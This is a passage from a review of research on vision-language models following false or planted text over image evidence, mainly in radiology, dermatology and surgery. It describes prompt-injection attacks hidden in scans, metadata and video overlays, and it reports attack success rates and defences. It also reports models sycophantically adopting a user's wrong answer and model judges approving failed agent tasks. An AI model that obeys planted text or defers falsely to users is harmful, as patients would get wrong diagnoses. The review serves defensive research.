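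Changing the index directly led to a similar result. When Wu and colleagues kept only the most informative 10% of image tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B's index fell from 15.6 to 3.5, but its accuracy barely changed (33.2% to 33.7%). Removing 90% at random lowered the index just as much and reduced accuracy to 30.3%. If low attention per image token had been limiting accuracy, reducing the imbalance this much should have raised it. The result is useful for making models faster, but none of the questions included false text, so it's unknown whether removing tokens would prevent any overrides. Wu and colleagues describe the indices as diagnostic statistics, not causal measures.

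### Image keys and text queries

In *MaLoRA*, largely the same team (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reason why image tokens might receive too little attention. A model computes the keys for text and image tokens with the same matrix, but the image tokens come from a separate vision encoder, so their keys end up in a different region from the text keys. The model learned its queries mainly from text, so they should match text keys better.

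The researchers measured the separation between image keys and text keys with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets of points have the same distribution. In the first layer of three open models, the discrepancy was 0.57 to 0.95. When they split the image keys or the text keys into two groups and compared the two groups, the discrepancy was never above 0.09.

The two kinds of key clearly differ, but two separate groups of keys could match a query equally well, and a model has good reason to represent words and image patches differently. A bigger problem for this account is that the separation tends to shrink across the layers as the imbalance in attention grows. If the separation caused the imbalance, one would expect both to be large in the same layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the discrepancy falls from about 0.9 in an early layer to 0.06 in a middle one, while the dominance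 index reported by Wu and colleagues rises from 2.3 to 21. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, too, the discrepancy shrinks towards the last layers as the index grows. The two papers used slightly different questions, and discrepancies in different layers may not be strictly comparable.

The proposed fix, MaLoRA, is a better test because it changes the keys. It adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model: one set for image keys, another for text keys, and a gate that chooses between them. During training, one penalty pushes the two groups of keys together and another preserves the relationships among the image keys. This lowered the early-layer discrepancy between image and text keys by only 0.03 to 0.18, from starting values between 0.44 and 0.93, so most of the separation remained. All three models were still at least as accurate on all 14 benchmarks as with ordinary fine-tuning of the same kind.

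Moving the keys closer probably didn't produce most of that gain. On a set of visual maths problems, the full method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.65 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Training the gate alone raised it by 1.78 points, while using only the penalty that pushes the keys together raised it by 0.06. The penalty did more when combined with the other parts. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the penalty alone added 1.67 points, nearly as much as the gate alone (1.78).

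Zheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on Deng and colleagues' set of photographs with irrelevant passages. The model scored 72.2% with MaLoRA and 71.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Irrelevant text seldom misleads models much. Zheng and colleagues didn't report results with the false descriptions, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### Weighing the image against an expectation

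A model might also have no general bias towards text and instead weigh one piece of evidence against another. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied this with images that contradict what a model would predict. Asked without an image what sits on a pirate's shoulder, a model will probably answer "a parrot", but one test image shows an eagle there. The model is given no false description, so the pull towards "parrot" comes from what it learned in training.

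They tested eleven open models with eight different designs, mainly on about 400 odd scenes per model. They kept only the scenes where the model chose the expected answer when it had no image. Given a clear image, the models preferred the answer it showed in 64% to 82% of cases. The researchers then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted this equation:

log-odds that the image's answer wins = a × log(clarity) − b × strength of expectation + c

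The strength of the expectation is how much the model prefers the expected answer when it is given no image. Clarity is 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of σ pixels. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the exponent on clarity, a, was 0.31, so a blur of 8 pixels multiplies the odds that the model follows the image by about 0.27, whether the expectation is weak or strong. Clarity had a reliable effect in all eleven models, and the strength of the expectation had a reliable effect in all but Gemma-3-12B. Clarity also mattered for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

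The two cues consistently affect whether a model reports the parrot or the eagle, but they explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so most of it is still unexplained.

Vankadaru and DuTell also found that blurring only the contradicting object, such as the eagle, shifted preferences towards the expected answer in most models, while turning an equal area elsewhere grey had almost no effect. When the whole image was blurred, restoring just the object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points. But sharpening an object that was already clear didn't help, and cropping the image to the object usually made things worse. If this holds for X-rays, enhancing a clear film is unlikely to make a model rely on it more.

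To trace the information inside the models, researchers replaced some internal values from the original image with values from a greyscale copy and checked where this changed the answer. Evidence about the object moved from the image tokens to the position where the model forms its answer between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. In most models, a small group of attention heads then added it to the answer. In seven of the eight designs, replacing the output of the top 20 heads with its average reversed 4% to 25% of the decisions that had favoured the image. Amplifying the same heads restored the image-based answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the expectation had overridden the image. On a second set of images, this worked better than amplifying randomly chosen heads in just five of nine models, and it also made too many correct answers wrong.

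So these heads carry evidence from the image, but amplifying them doesn't solve the problem. They also seem to work when there is no conflict. Vankadaru and DuTell found that disabling them weakened the model's preference for the correct answer about as much when the image and the expectation agreed as when they conflicted. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) concludes instead that heads of this type form a dedicated mechanism for resolving conflicts, because blocking their attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on a test of whether objects are present. The results may be compatible, because a model's preference for the right answer can weaken considerably before its answer changes, particularly on easy yes-or-no questions.

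A learned expectation differs from a false note, but text can influence such expectations. In three LLaVA models, adding words that strengthened or weakened the expectation moved the answers in the predicted direction. A note reading "pneumonia" might work partly by strengthening the expectation of pneumonia, but a model could also copy the word straight into its answer.

Barua and colleagues did use false passages, and a similar rule fitted their results. They also checked whether models combine the two sources or just follow the one that gives them more confidence. Predictions based only on that source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less of the variation in preferences than predictions based on both. The weights they estimated using blurred images and scrambled words worked almost as well when they instead blacked out parts of the image and made the passage less relevant.

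On one set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B weighted textual evidence about two-thirds as heavily as visual evidence. But the text supplied 2.9 times as much evidence, so it still contributed nearly twice as much to the answer. The rule describes how a model uses its evidence, but doesn't explain why a false sentence provides such strong evidence in the first place.

### Agreeing with the person who wrote the text

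The model may follow the text partly because a person appears to believe it. This would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. According to *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), researchers commonly attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback that rewards agreement more than accuracy.

Many experiments can't show whether a model is simply agreeing with the user or using the user's claim as evidence. In an example from *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly counted three football players in an image, then answered "two" after the prompt suggested that number. They may have been agreeing with the user, or treating the user's count as evidence from someone who had also seen the picture. It is harder to explain by evidence alone why, in one experiment, GPT-4o gave in far more often to bare insistence than to a logical argument.

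A more direct test would check whether a model notices a conflict and hides it. In *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026) gave four open models chest X-rays with mismatched reports and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. None of the models answered that the image contradicted the report. Qwen2-VL answered "supports" at least 99% of the time, while the two LLaVA models often failed to give a valid answer.

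The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal values to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Its area under the ROC curve was only 0.638 to 0.654. They took this as a sign that the models register the mismatch internally. But the numbers of X-rays suggest another explanation. The 738 matching pairs seem to consist of the same X-rays as the mismatched ones, which gives this breakdown:

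| | Normal report | Abnormal report |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | 257 | 481 |
| Mismatched pairs | 481 | 257 |

A classifier that ignored the image and guessed "matching" whenever the report was abnormal would score 0.652. The models' internal values may therefore reflect only what kind of report the models were given. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a text-only test.

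This also weakens their next experiment. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal values for mismatched and matching pairs, then added it while InternVL2-8B was answering, hoping to bring out a hidden contradiction. The model still never reported one, though its "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. If that difference mostly represented "normal report", adding it would not be expected to reveal a conflict. With the "inconclusive" option removed, the model reported contradictions in at most 3% of mismatched cases, compared with 1.3% of matching ones.

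Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the models are uncertain and aren't concealing anything. They seem right about concealment in these models, but the models may not have detected the mismatch between the text and the image. The researchers did not check how well the models could read the X-rays, and a model that can't tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one would not detect the contradiction and so could not be concealing it.

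The best evidence that a tendency to agree with the user makes models follow text comes from *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026). In its conversations, a user challenged a medical model's answer and backed the challenge with an image of a fabricated document, while the real scan remained available. Some replies explicitly rejected the document but still adopted the user's answer. If the models had only been weighing evidence, rejecting the document should have left their answers unchanged. The document made some models more likely to adopt the user's answer and others less likely.

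Even this doesn't show that human feedback caused the behaviour. To test that, researchers would need to give one model the same false notes before and after its feedback training, and none of these experiments did.

Researchers also use "sycophancy" for behaviour that involves no false claim. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) apply "visual sycophancy" to models that answer as if an image showed something even though their internal values indicate that it is blank. In Qwen2.5-VL, this rose from 25.5% of cases in the 7-billion-parameter model to 40.1% in the 72-billion-parameter model. It nearly disappeared in the newer Qwen3-VL. This behaviour is closer to a mirage than an override, but the results suggest that newer training can remove a behaviour that increasing model size makes worse.

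### Training a model to depend on the image

If text bias comes from training, a different training reward might remove it. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* and called the result CORAL. For each medical question, they found a very similar image with a different recorded answer, known as a hard negative. The model received one point for answering correctly and half a point if its answer changed when they swapped in the hard negative, so a model that ignored the image couldn't receive the half point.

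They tested CORAL on 400 questions, with the real image and with three replacements.

| Image | Original model | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Blank | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Cut into patches and shuffled | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| None | 34.5% | 50.8% |

Accuracy rose by about 7 points with the real image and by just as much with a blank one. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from learning how these benchmarks word their questions and answers. The training images came from three of the four benchmarks in the test, an overlap Zafar and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy rose even more without any image, which may be partly because CORAL refused fewer questions.

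CORAL was also less sensitive to the image by one of Zafar and colleagues' main measures. Shuffling the patches left 69.8% of its answers unchanged, compared with 51.8% for the original model. They report this as an unfavourable result, but put more emphasis on the share of questions that a model got wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one, which fell from 14% to 6%. However, a model that changes fewer answers has fewer chances to make this error. As a share of changed answers, these errors fell less steeply, from about 29% to 20%.

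The reward may be part of the problem, because it gives credit for any change of answer, including a change to a wrong one. The hard negatives had a different recorded answer, but apparently to their own question, which might not be the one the model was answering. Some pairs had a similarity score of 1.00, so the "different" image may have been the same picture taken from another question. If so, the model could get the extra half point only by giving two different answers to the same image.

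Ordinary reward training did no better. Another version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on about 23,000 medical questions with images and rewarded only for correct answers, scored 58.8% with the real images and 54.8% with none. Adding multimodal examples, the remedy implied by the imbalance theory, may thus teach a model to rely even more on the text if the questions can be answered without the images.

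Zafar and colleagues did not add false text to any of the questions, so their results don't show whether CORAL would resist a misleading note. The fine-tuning by Deng and colleagues is better evidence that training can reduce text overrides, because both their training examples and their test included false descriptions.

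## False text planted in scans and web pages

A model that follows usually accurate notes will make some errors, more or less at random. But an outsider who can write into the model's input can choose which patient gets a false note and what to write in it. Because that note is written to deceive, the reliability of the other notes is no reason to trust it, and the model's tendency to follow text lets the outsider choose its answer.

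Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that hospitals often receive images from outside practices, and that hospitals using a commercial model will probably send those images on to another company. False text can also be part of the image itself, so it stays with the scan when it is sent on.

### False reports on brain scans

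In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether brain MRI scans showed a tumour, and analysed 27,000 answers drawn from 600 MRI studies. (OCR, optical character recognition, is the reading of text in an image.) Some scans carried a visible false radiology report, and others carried text visible to the models but not to people. The researchers also tested a defensive prompt. None of the models had been validated for clinical diagnosis. The figures are medians across the models.

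| Scans | Accuracy | False-positive rate | "Attack success rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.69 | 0.41 | |
| With a visible false report | | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| With hidden text | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| With hidden text and a defensive prompt | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

With the visible report, all ten models called every healthy scan abnormal, so their specificity was 0.00.

A model that always answers "tumour" has a sensitivity of 100%, well above the median of 79% on clean scans. LLaVA-Med-7B got a perfect score on diseased X-rays in the same way, by always saying yes. Even with the defensive prompt, three models called every healthy scan abnormal when the hidden text was present. Someone who looked only at how many tumours these models caught might think the prompt had worked.

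The visible false reports seem to have made the models miss tumours as well as call healthy scans abnormal. In both rows that give an accuracy and an attack success rate, the two add up to one, so the success rate is probably the share of wrong answers. If so, the median model got only about 3% of the scans right with a visible false report. About half of the scans seem to have shown a tumour, because the clean accuracy (0.69) is midway between the sensitivity (0.79) and the specificity (0.59). A model that always answered "tumour" would therefore have been right about half the time. To score 3%, a model must also have missed nearly all the tumours, presumably because the reports described those scans as tumour-free.

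On this reading, the "success rate" also includes errors the models would have made anyway, since they got 31% of the clean scans wrong. Hidden text lowered median accuracy by 26 percentage points, and the defensive prompt recovered 13 of them, bringing accuracy to 56%, only slightly better than tossing a coin.

Akbasli and colleagues describe the hidden text as imperceptible to human reviewers, but their summary of the results doesn't include radiologists' diagnoses of the same scans, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better. A visible report might sway a radiologist, as false histories did in the older experiments. Hidden text could not, but a radiologist comparing the scan with the model's answer also couldn't see what had misled the model.

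### Words inside a picture

This weakness is older than today's vision-language models. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) recounts that in 2021 Goh and colleagues found it in CLIP, an OpenAI model that can classify images by matching them with written descriptions. A misleading written label could override what the image showed. A year later, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked the problem to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts.

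Ordinary medical images can have a similar effect without an attacker. Takeda and Sakai (2026), in *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, studied how vision encoders represent breast ultrasound images, some with notes and markings on them. Every model grouped the images partly by these additions, and some of the groups reflected what the words meant. Models without medical training were especially vulnerable. The vision encoder can therefore encode the meaning of the words along with the evidence about the tissue, before the language model processes anything.

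Newer models remain vulnerable. In April 2026, Güler, Kraus and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on close-up images of 26 melanomas and 26 benign moles (*AI in Dermato-Oncology*, 2026). They added a one-word diagnosis, always the opposite of the true one, to the picture, the file's metadata, or both. The models were right 58% to 62% of the time without the word and at most 1.9% of the time with it, wherever it was placed.

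Scores this far below chance mean that the models were following the planted word. To make them wrong almost every time, an attacker must know the true diagnosis, so Güler and colleagues call their test a worst case. But an attacker who didn't know the diagnosis could still do serious harm while barely changing the accuracy. If all 52 images carried the word "benign" and the models followed it, they would miss every melanoma and still score 50%.

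The models read these images poorly, so they had little visual evidence to contradict the planted word, and deferring to it is partly excusable. Even on images without planted text, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 22 of the 26 melanomas.

The models presented the planted diagnosis as their own assessment, which is harder to justify. Their average confidence was at least as high as on clean images. Their answers about the patient and the lesion, such as its location on the body, were about as accurate as before (44.3%, compared with 45.9%), so nothing else in the output would have raised suspicion.

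Repeating the questions didn't expose the errors either. Güler and colleagues asked each question three times, and the models contradicted themselves on 15% to 25% of the clean images but on no more than 1.9% of the altered ones. Judging reliability by consistency would therefore have favored the wrong answers.

### A web page that names the wrong brand

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to deceive its customers. Software can detect them by identifying the brand on a page and checking whether the page's address belongs to that company. Deng and colleagues tested brand identification with 2,500 web pages, giving each model a screenshot and the text from the page's code. In one version, they added an invented brand name to the genuine text. If a model reports the invented brand, the software can't check the page's address because that brand has no official address to compare. In another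 version, they replaced the page's text with an unrelated Wikipedia passage.

| Model | Screenshot alone | With the invented brand | With unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.7% | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.8% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 84.4% | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| Phi-3.5 | 84.4% | 60.7% | 16.4% |
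| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 66.3% | 53.5% | 52.8% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.4% | 41.4% | 60.9% |

The table leaves out the two smaller LLaVA models, because the paper gives two different scores for each of them with the invented brand.

The invented brand lowered Molmo-7B-D's accuracy by 46 percentage points but did not lower Claude Sonnet's, so accepting text alongside images does not by itself make a model follow false text. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen2-VL-7B is about as large as Molmo-7B-D and lost only three points. Training can help, since the fine-tuning that made Qwen2-VL-7B more robust on photographs also raised its average accuracy over the three kinds of page text (genuine, false and unrelated) from 81.9% to 88.8%.

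Some of the losses probably have little to do with models relying on a false claim. Phi-3.5 did far worse with an unrelated passage, which made no claim about the page, than with the invented brand. Perhaps the long stretch of irrelevant text disrupted it. Molmo-7B-D did worse with the invented brand than with the unrelated passage, so its losses look more like the result of relying on the false claim.

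Claude Sonnet's perfect resistance also came on a fairly easy test. The prompt called the screenshot the primary source and warned that the text might contain attacks, and the invented name didn't belong to any company the model could have recognized. Claude Sonnet could also have ignored the page text with almost no loss of accuracy, which was 90.6% when the text was genuine.

A later model from the same company, Claude Opus 4.7, followed the planted word on almost every skin image. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the models were much better at identifying brands from screenshots than at telling melanomas from moles. A model's resistance to planted text on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

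### Obeying an order or believing a claim

Planted text can be an order ("report no tumour") or a claim ("there is no tumour"). A model that refuses every order it finds in an image could still treat every claim there as true.

Clusmann and colleagues tested whether models would follow instructions planted as text. They used images from 18 patients, ranging from CT scans to microscope slides, all of which showed cancer. The text told the models to report that the organ looked healthy.

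| Model | Cancers missed without planted text | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

They then tried three defences: a prompt that told the model to behave ethically, a second copy of the model that checked the first one's answer, and both together. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited. With the ethical prompt, its share of successful attacks fell from 64.8% to 27.8%. The experiment included no healthy patients, so it can't show whether the prompt also caused false alarms.

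An appeal to ethics may lead a model to disobey an order to hide a cancer, because the two conflict. It would probably help less against a false claim that there is no tumour, because a model that has accepted the claim can report no tumour without going against the appeal.

Clusmann and colleagues think prompt injection is probably a fundamental problem of these models and not easy to fix. That may be right in the sense that no model is completely safe, but models differed widely in both their experiment and the web-page test, which shows that developers can reduce the problem.

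In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) showed four models 100 short video clips, mostly of keyhole surgery, and gave them tasks such as spotting bleeding or a needle left in the patient. False status messages that stayed on screen throughout the clip, such as a report that a detection system had found no bleeding, lowered average accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

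A real detection system's output would be good evidence, so believing such a message isn't foolish in itself. But the models followed false messages even when they could answer correctly from the clip alone. Qwen 2.5-VL recognized bleeding in all ten clips that showed it, but in only 42% of its attempts when on-screen text falsely said there was none. On ten clips without bleeding, a false report of bleeding cut its accuracy from 70% to 3%.

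Gemini 2.5 Pro held up better. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 77% on the clips with bleeding and from 90% to 67% on those without. Some of its answers also included a warning that the message did not fit the video, which is better than silently choosing one source because the surgeon learns of the conflict.

When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding, the false message made these assessments less accurate too. They conclude that the text disrupts perception as well as changing the final answer. But the message could have led a model to "no bleeding" first, and the model could then have produced assessments to fit, much as the radiologists at McMaster seem to have interpreted doubtful signs to fit an overall judgment. In either case, a doctor who read the model's reasoning would find false observations that seemed to support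 the wrong answer.

All of these attacks took place in experiments, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are in practice.

### What each defence can stop

One defence is to mark where each piece of text came from and train the model to follow instructions only from its user. This suits planted instructions, because their source is enough reason to ignore them. It helps less with planted claims, because a sentence found in a scan may be true or false. Marking is also harder when the words are part of the image, because the vision encoder can mix their meaning with the visual evidence.

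Akbasli and colleagues want developers to treat all text inside images as untrusted. The model should never obey orders in that text, but the rule is harder to apply to claims, because scans also carry legitimate text, such as the marker that distinguishes left from right. The model would have to use the marker but doubt a diagnosis written next to it.

Prompts have not reliably protected models from misleading text. In the brain-scan experiment, the defensive prompt recovered half of the lost accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested a prompt that made models inspect an image for suspicious text before answering. On 8,558 pairs of questions and images with misleading words, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy only from 46.8% to 52.0%, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 72.7% to 71.9%.

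Removing the text before the model receives the image works against both orders and claims, because the words never reach the model. In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues found that changing how the words looked raised average accuracy only from 57.1% to 64.6%. Deleting the words or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% the models scored on clean images.

The difficulty is that people often need a model to read text in images. Lu and colleagues therefore developed a method, QuISE, that tries to remove only the influence of misleading words:

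1. The model identifies any text in the image that might affect its answer.
2. Software makes two copies of the image and replaces that text with a different irrelevant word in each.
3. The model answers the question again for both copies.
4. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the original one.

If the picture alone is enough to answer the question, the two answers should agree despite the replacement words. If the question is about a street sign, the answers will probably differ, and QuISE goes back to the answer based on the real sign.

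Across four models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the misleading words had caused. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept about 80% of its usual score on ordinary questions that required reading. Deleting the text worked slightly better against attacks, but the models then kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of their usual score on the reading questions than they did with QuISE.

When its two answers disagree, QuISE returns the original one, which may come from the planted text. A hospital could instead have a person examine the scan whenever the answers disagree. Lu and colleagues did not test the method on medical images, where replacing words could also cover part of the anatomy.

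All of these methods depend on finding the text. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a set of medical questions with images, used GPT-5.4-mini to list every visible word in each image without judging whether it gave away the answer. Software might also find text that people can't see, since hidden text only works if a machine can read it. Güler and colleagues recommend removing the data stored with image files as well, because a false word there did as much damage as one in the picture. They did not test any defences.

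Cleaning the image does not remove a false note from the patient's record, and deleting all the notes would remove the helpful ones too. The most useful protection for notes is probably provenance controls, Akbasli and colleagues' term for tracking where each image and piece of text came from. A hospital could then refuse text from unknown writers, or at least keep it from the model until someone had checked it. These controls would not stop a dishonest employee or catch an honest doctor's note about the wrong patient.

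## Whether a human or automated check catches text-driven errors

A hospital can have a person or a second model check each answer for errors caused by false notes, but a checker who reads the same note can make the same error. A confident report based on that note gives the checker another reason to agree.

### Reading after someone else

Radiologists call it "satisfaction of report" when a reader trusts an earlier report too much and repeats its mistake. Onder and colleagues describe a man with a history of larynx cancer whose follow-up neck scans also showed the tops of his lungs. Successive reports mentioned scarring there, and the radiologists relied on them instead of examining the area carefully. They repeatedly missed a nodule growing within the scars. It was large by the time anyone noticed it, and a biopsy showed lung cancer.

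Hiding earlier records might prevent some errors but cause others. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, cite an analysis in which two radiologists classified the causes of 656 delayed diagnoses. Over-reliance on an earlier report contributed to 12% of them, and failure to consult earlier scans or reports contributed to 11%. In the larynx case, the old reports caused the error, but the old scans would have helped because they showed the nodule growing.

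A computer's suggestion can have a similar effect, known as automation bias. In the best-known radiology experiment on it, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

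| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment did not test radiologists without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the results describe how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how well any real product works.

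Following the AI's suggestions was reasonable, since a radiologist who copied every one would have been right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. Based on the percentages in the table, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of the mammograms overall and the very experienced ones on about 71%. But the inexperienced radiologists were a poor check on the AI, because they misrated four in five of the mammograms where its suggestion was wrong.

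### Newer experiments with wrong AI findings

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many cases the AI had got wrong.

| Cases | Readers' median result without AI | With AI |
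|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% detected | 39% detected |
| 14 healthy cases the AI flagged | 21% cleared | 39% cleared |

Surprisingly, false alarms made the readers more accurate. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a healthy woman whose mammogram carried three AI marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had scored its marks at only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

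Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to flag anything the second time, which would both lower detection and raise specificity. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the AI may not have caused all of that change. Separating these explanations would require knowing how the readers' answers changed on the cases the AI got right.

The readers' eyes also settled on fewer spots when the AI had missed a cancer. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the missed cancers to this. But the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, which seems too little to explain a drop from 71% to 39%.

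Experience protected readers better in an experiment on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) in 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 without AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 readings with AI and 18 without, and very experienced readers in 19 either way.

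The results may differ from Taib's partly because a false alarm gives an expert something specific to examine and reject, while a missed cancer leaves nothing on the screen to question. If so, experienced checkers may catch a false note of disease more easily than a false note of normal findings.

Language models can also supply the misleading advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), wrong risk estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant breast cases. Residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation were about as accurate with wrong estimates as with right ones.

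### Editing a draft

An AI-drafted report could influence a radiologist more than a mark on an image would, because it supplies the wording as well as the conclusion. It also frames the case, as an imaging request that mentions only kidney stones does. The radiologist may check each sentence in the draft without looking for what the draft leaves out.

AI drafts can still help radiologists write better reports. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), one group of junior radiologists edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports while another wrote reports for the same patients from scratch. The edited reports had an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those written from scratch. A senior radiologist reviewed both before issuing a final report.

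An average like this can rise even if the junior radiologists miss most of the drafts' mistakes, as long as most drafts are good. Mistakes are common enough to matter. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a large comparison in which evaluators noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of unedited AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. To measure how well people check drafts, researchers would need to plant known errors in some of them, as Dratsch and colleagues did with ratings.

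### AI support can still improve reading overall

The experiments with wrong suggestions exaggerate how often AI misleads people in practice, because the researchers chose or created so many errors. When the AI is mostly right, its help can outweigh the harm. In *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms. With AI, their area under the ROC curve was 4% higher, their reading time did not differ, and they looked longer at the regions with lesions.

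The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's first results, from 2023. The trial compared standard reading by two radiologists with a procedure in which AI scored each mammogram's risk, and only the highest-risk mammograms went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group, with no increase in false positives and almost half the reading workload.

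Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of those might never have caused harm, so the health benefit of finding the extra cancers may be smaller than it appears. But the trial shows that automation bias need not cancel out the advantages of a good system.

### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use vision-language models to check other models' work. The checking model often receives an image and another model's written description of it, much like a radiologist who gets a scan with someone else's report.

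*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark. GPT-4o agreed with human raters 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Guessing would match the raters 50% of the time, so the extra detail was leading GPT-4o to choose the answer they had rejected.

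Zou and colleagues give examples where a judge answered the question correctly on its own and then chose a more detailed wrong answer, so poor vision did not cause those errors. The size of GPT-4o's gap is a little suspect because GPT-4o also decided which answers counted as more informative. Other judges, though, had gaps of more than 30 points.

Similar problems arise with web agents, models that operate a browser to carry out a task. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled 1,302 attempts as successes or failures. No model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts each judge approved had failed.

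In one attempt, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted this. Even with a screenshot of the final page, a GPT-4o mini judge's precision was only 64.5%, compared with 60.7% when it had just the agent's account of its reasoning and actions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the written reasoning, with the actions and screenshots held fixed, could sway judges.

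Hiding the agent's account from the judge would not solve the whole problem. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) left out the agents' written text and still found that judges approved too many attempts. In its main comparison, GPT-4.1 Mini caught only 40% of failed attempts and GPT-5 caught 78%. The judges came from several model families, so using a checker from a different company is not enough to make it strict.

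Judges may approve failed tasks partly because they lack evidence of failure. *OSReward* (2026) reports that 88% of judges' errors on one set of computer tasks were false approvals. False approvals were more common in long tasks, where the last five screenshots could not show whether the agent had done everything.

Checking chest X-ray reports is the closest of these tests to hospital use, and models did badly at it. *CorBenchX* (2025) used a language model to insert common errors into reports, then asked vision-language models to find them. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a detection accuracy of 50.6%.

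### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20% of the errors that got past the first, so together they miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. But if the same text misleads both on the same cases, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and together they still miss 20%.

Most real pairs of checkers will fall somewhere between. If r is the correlation between their misses, then:

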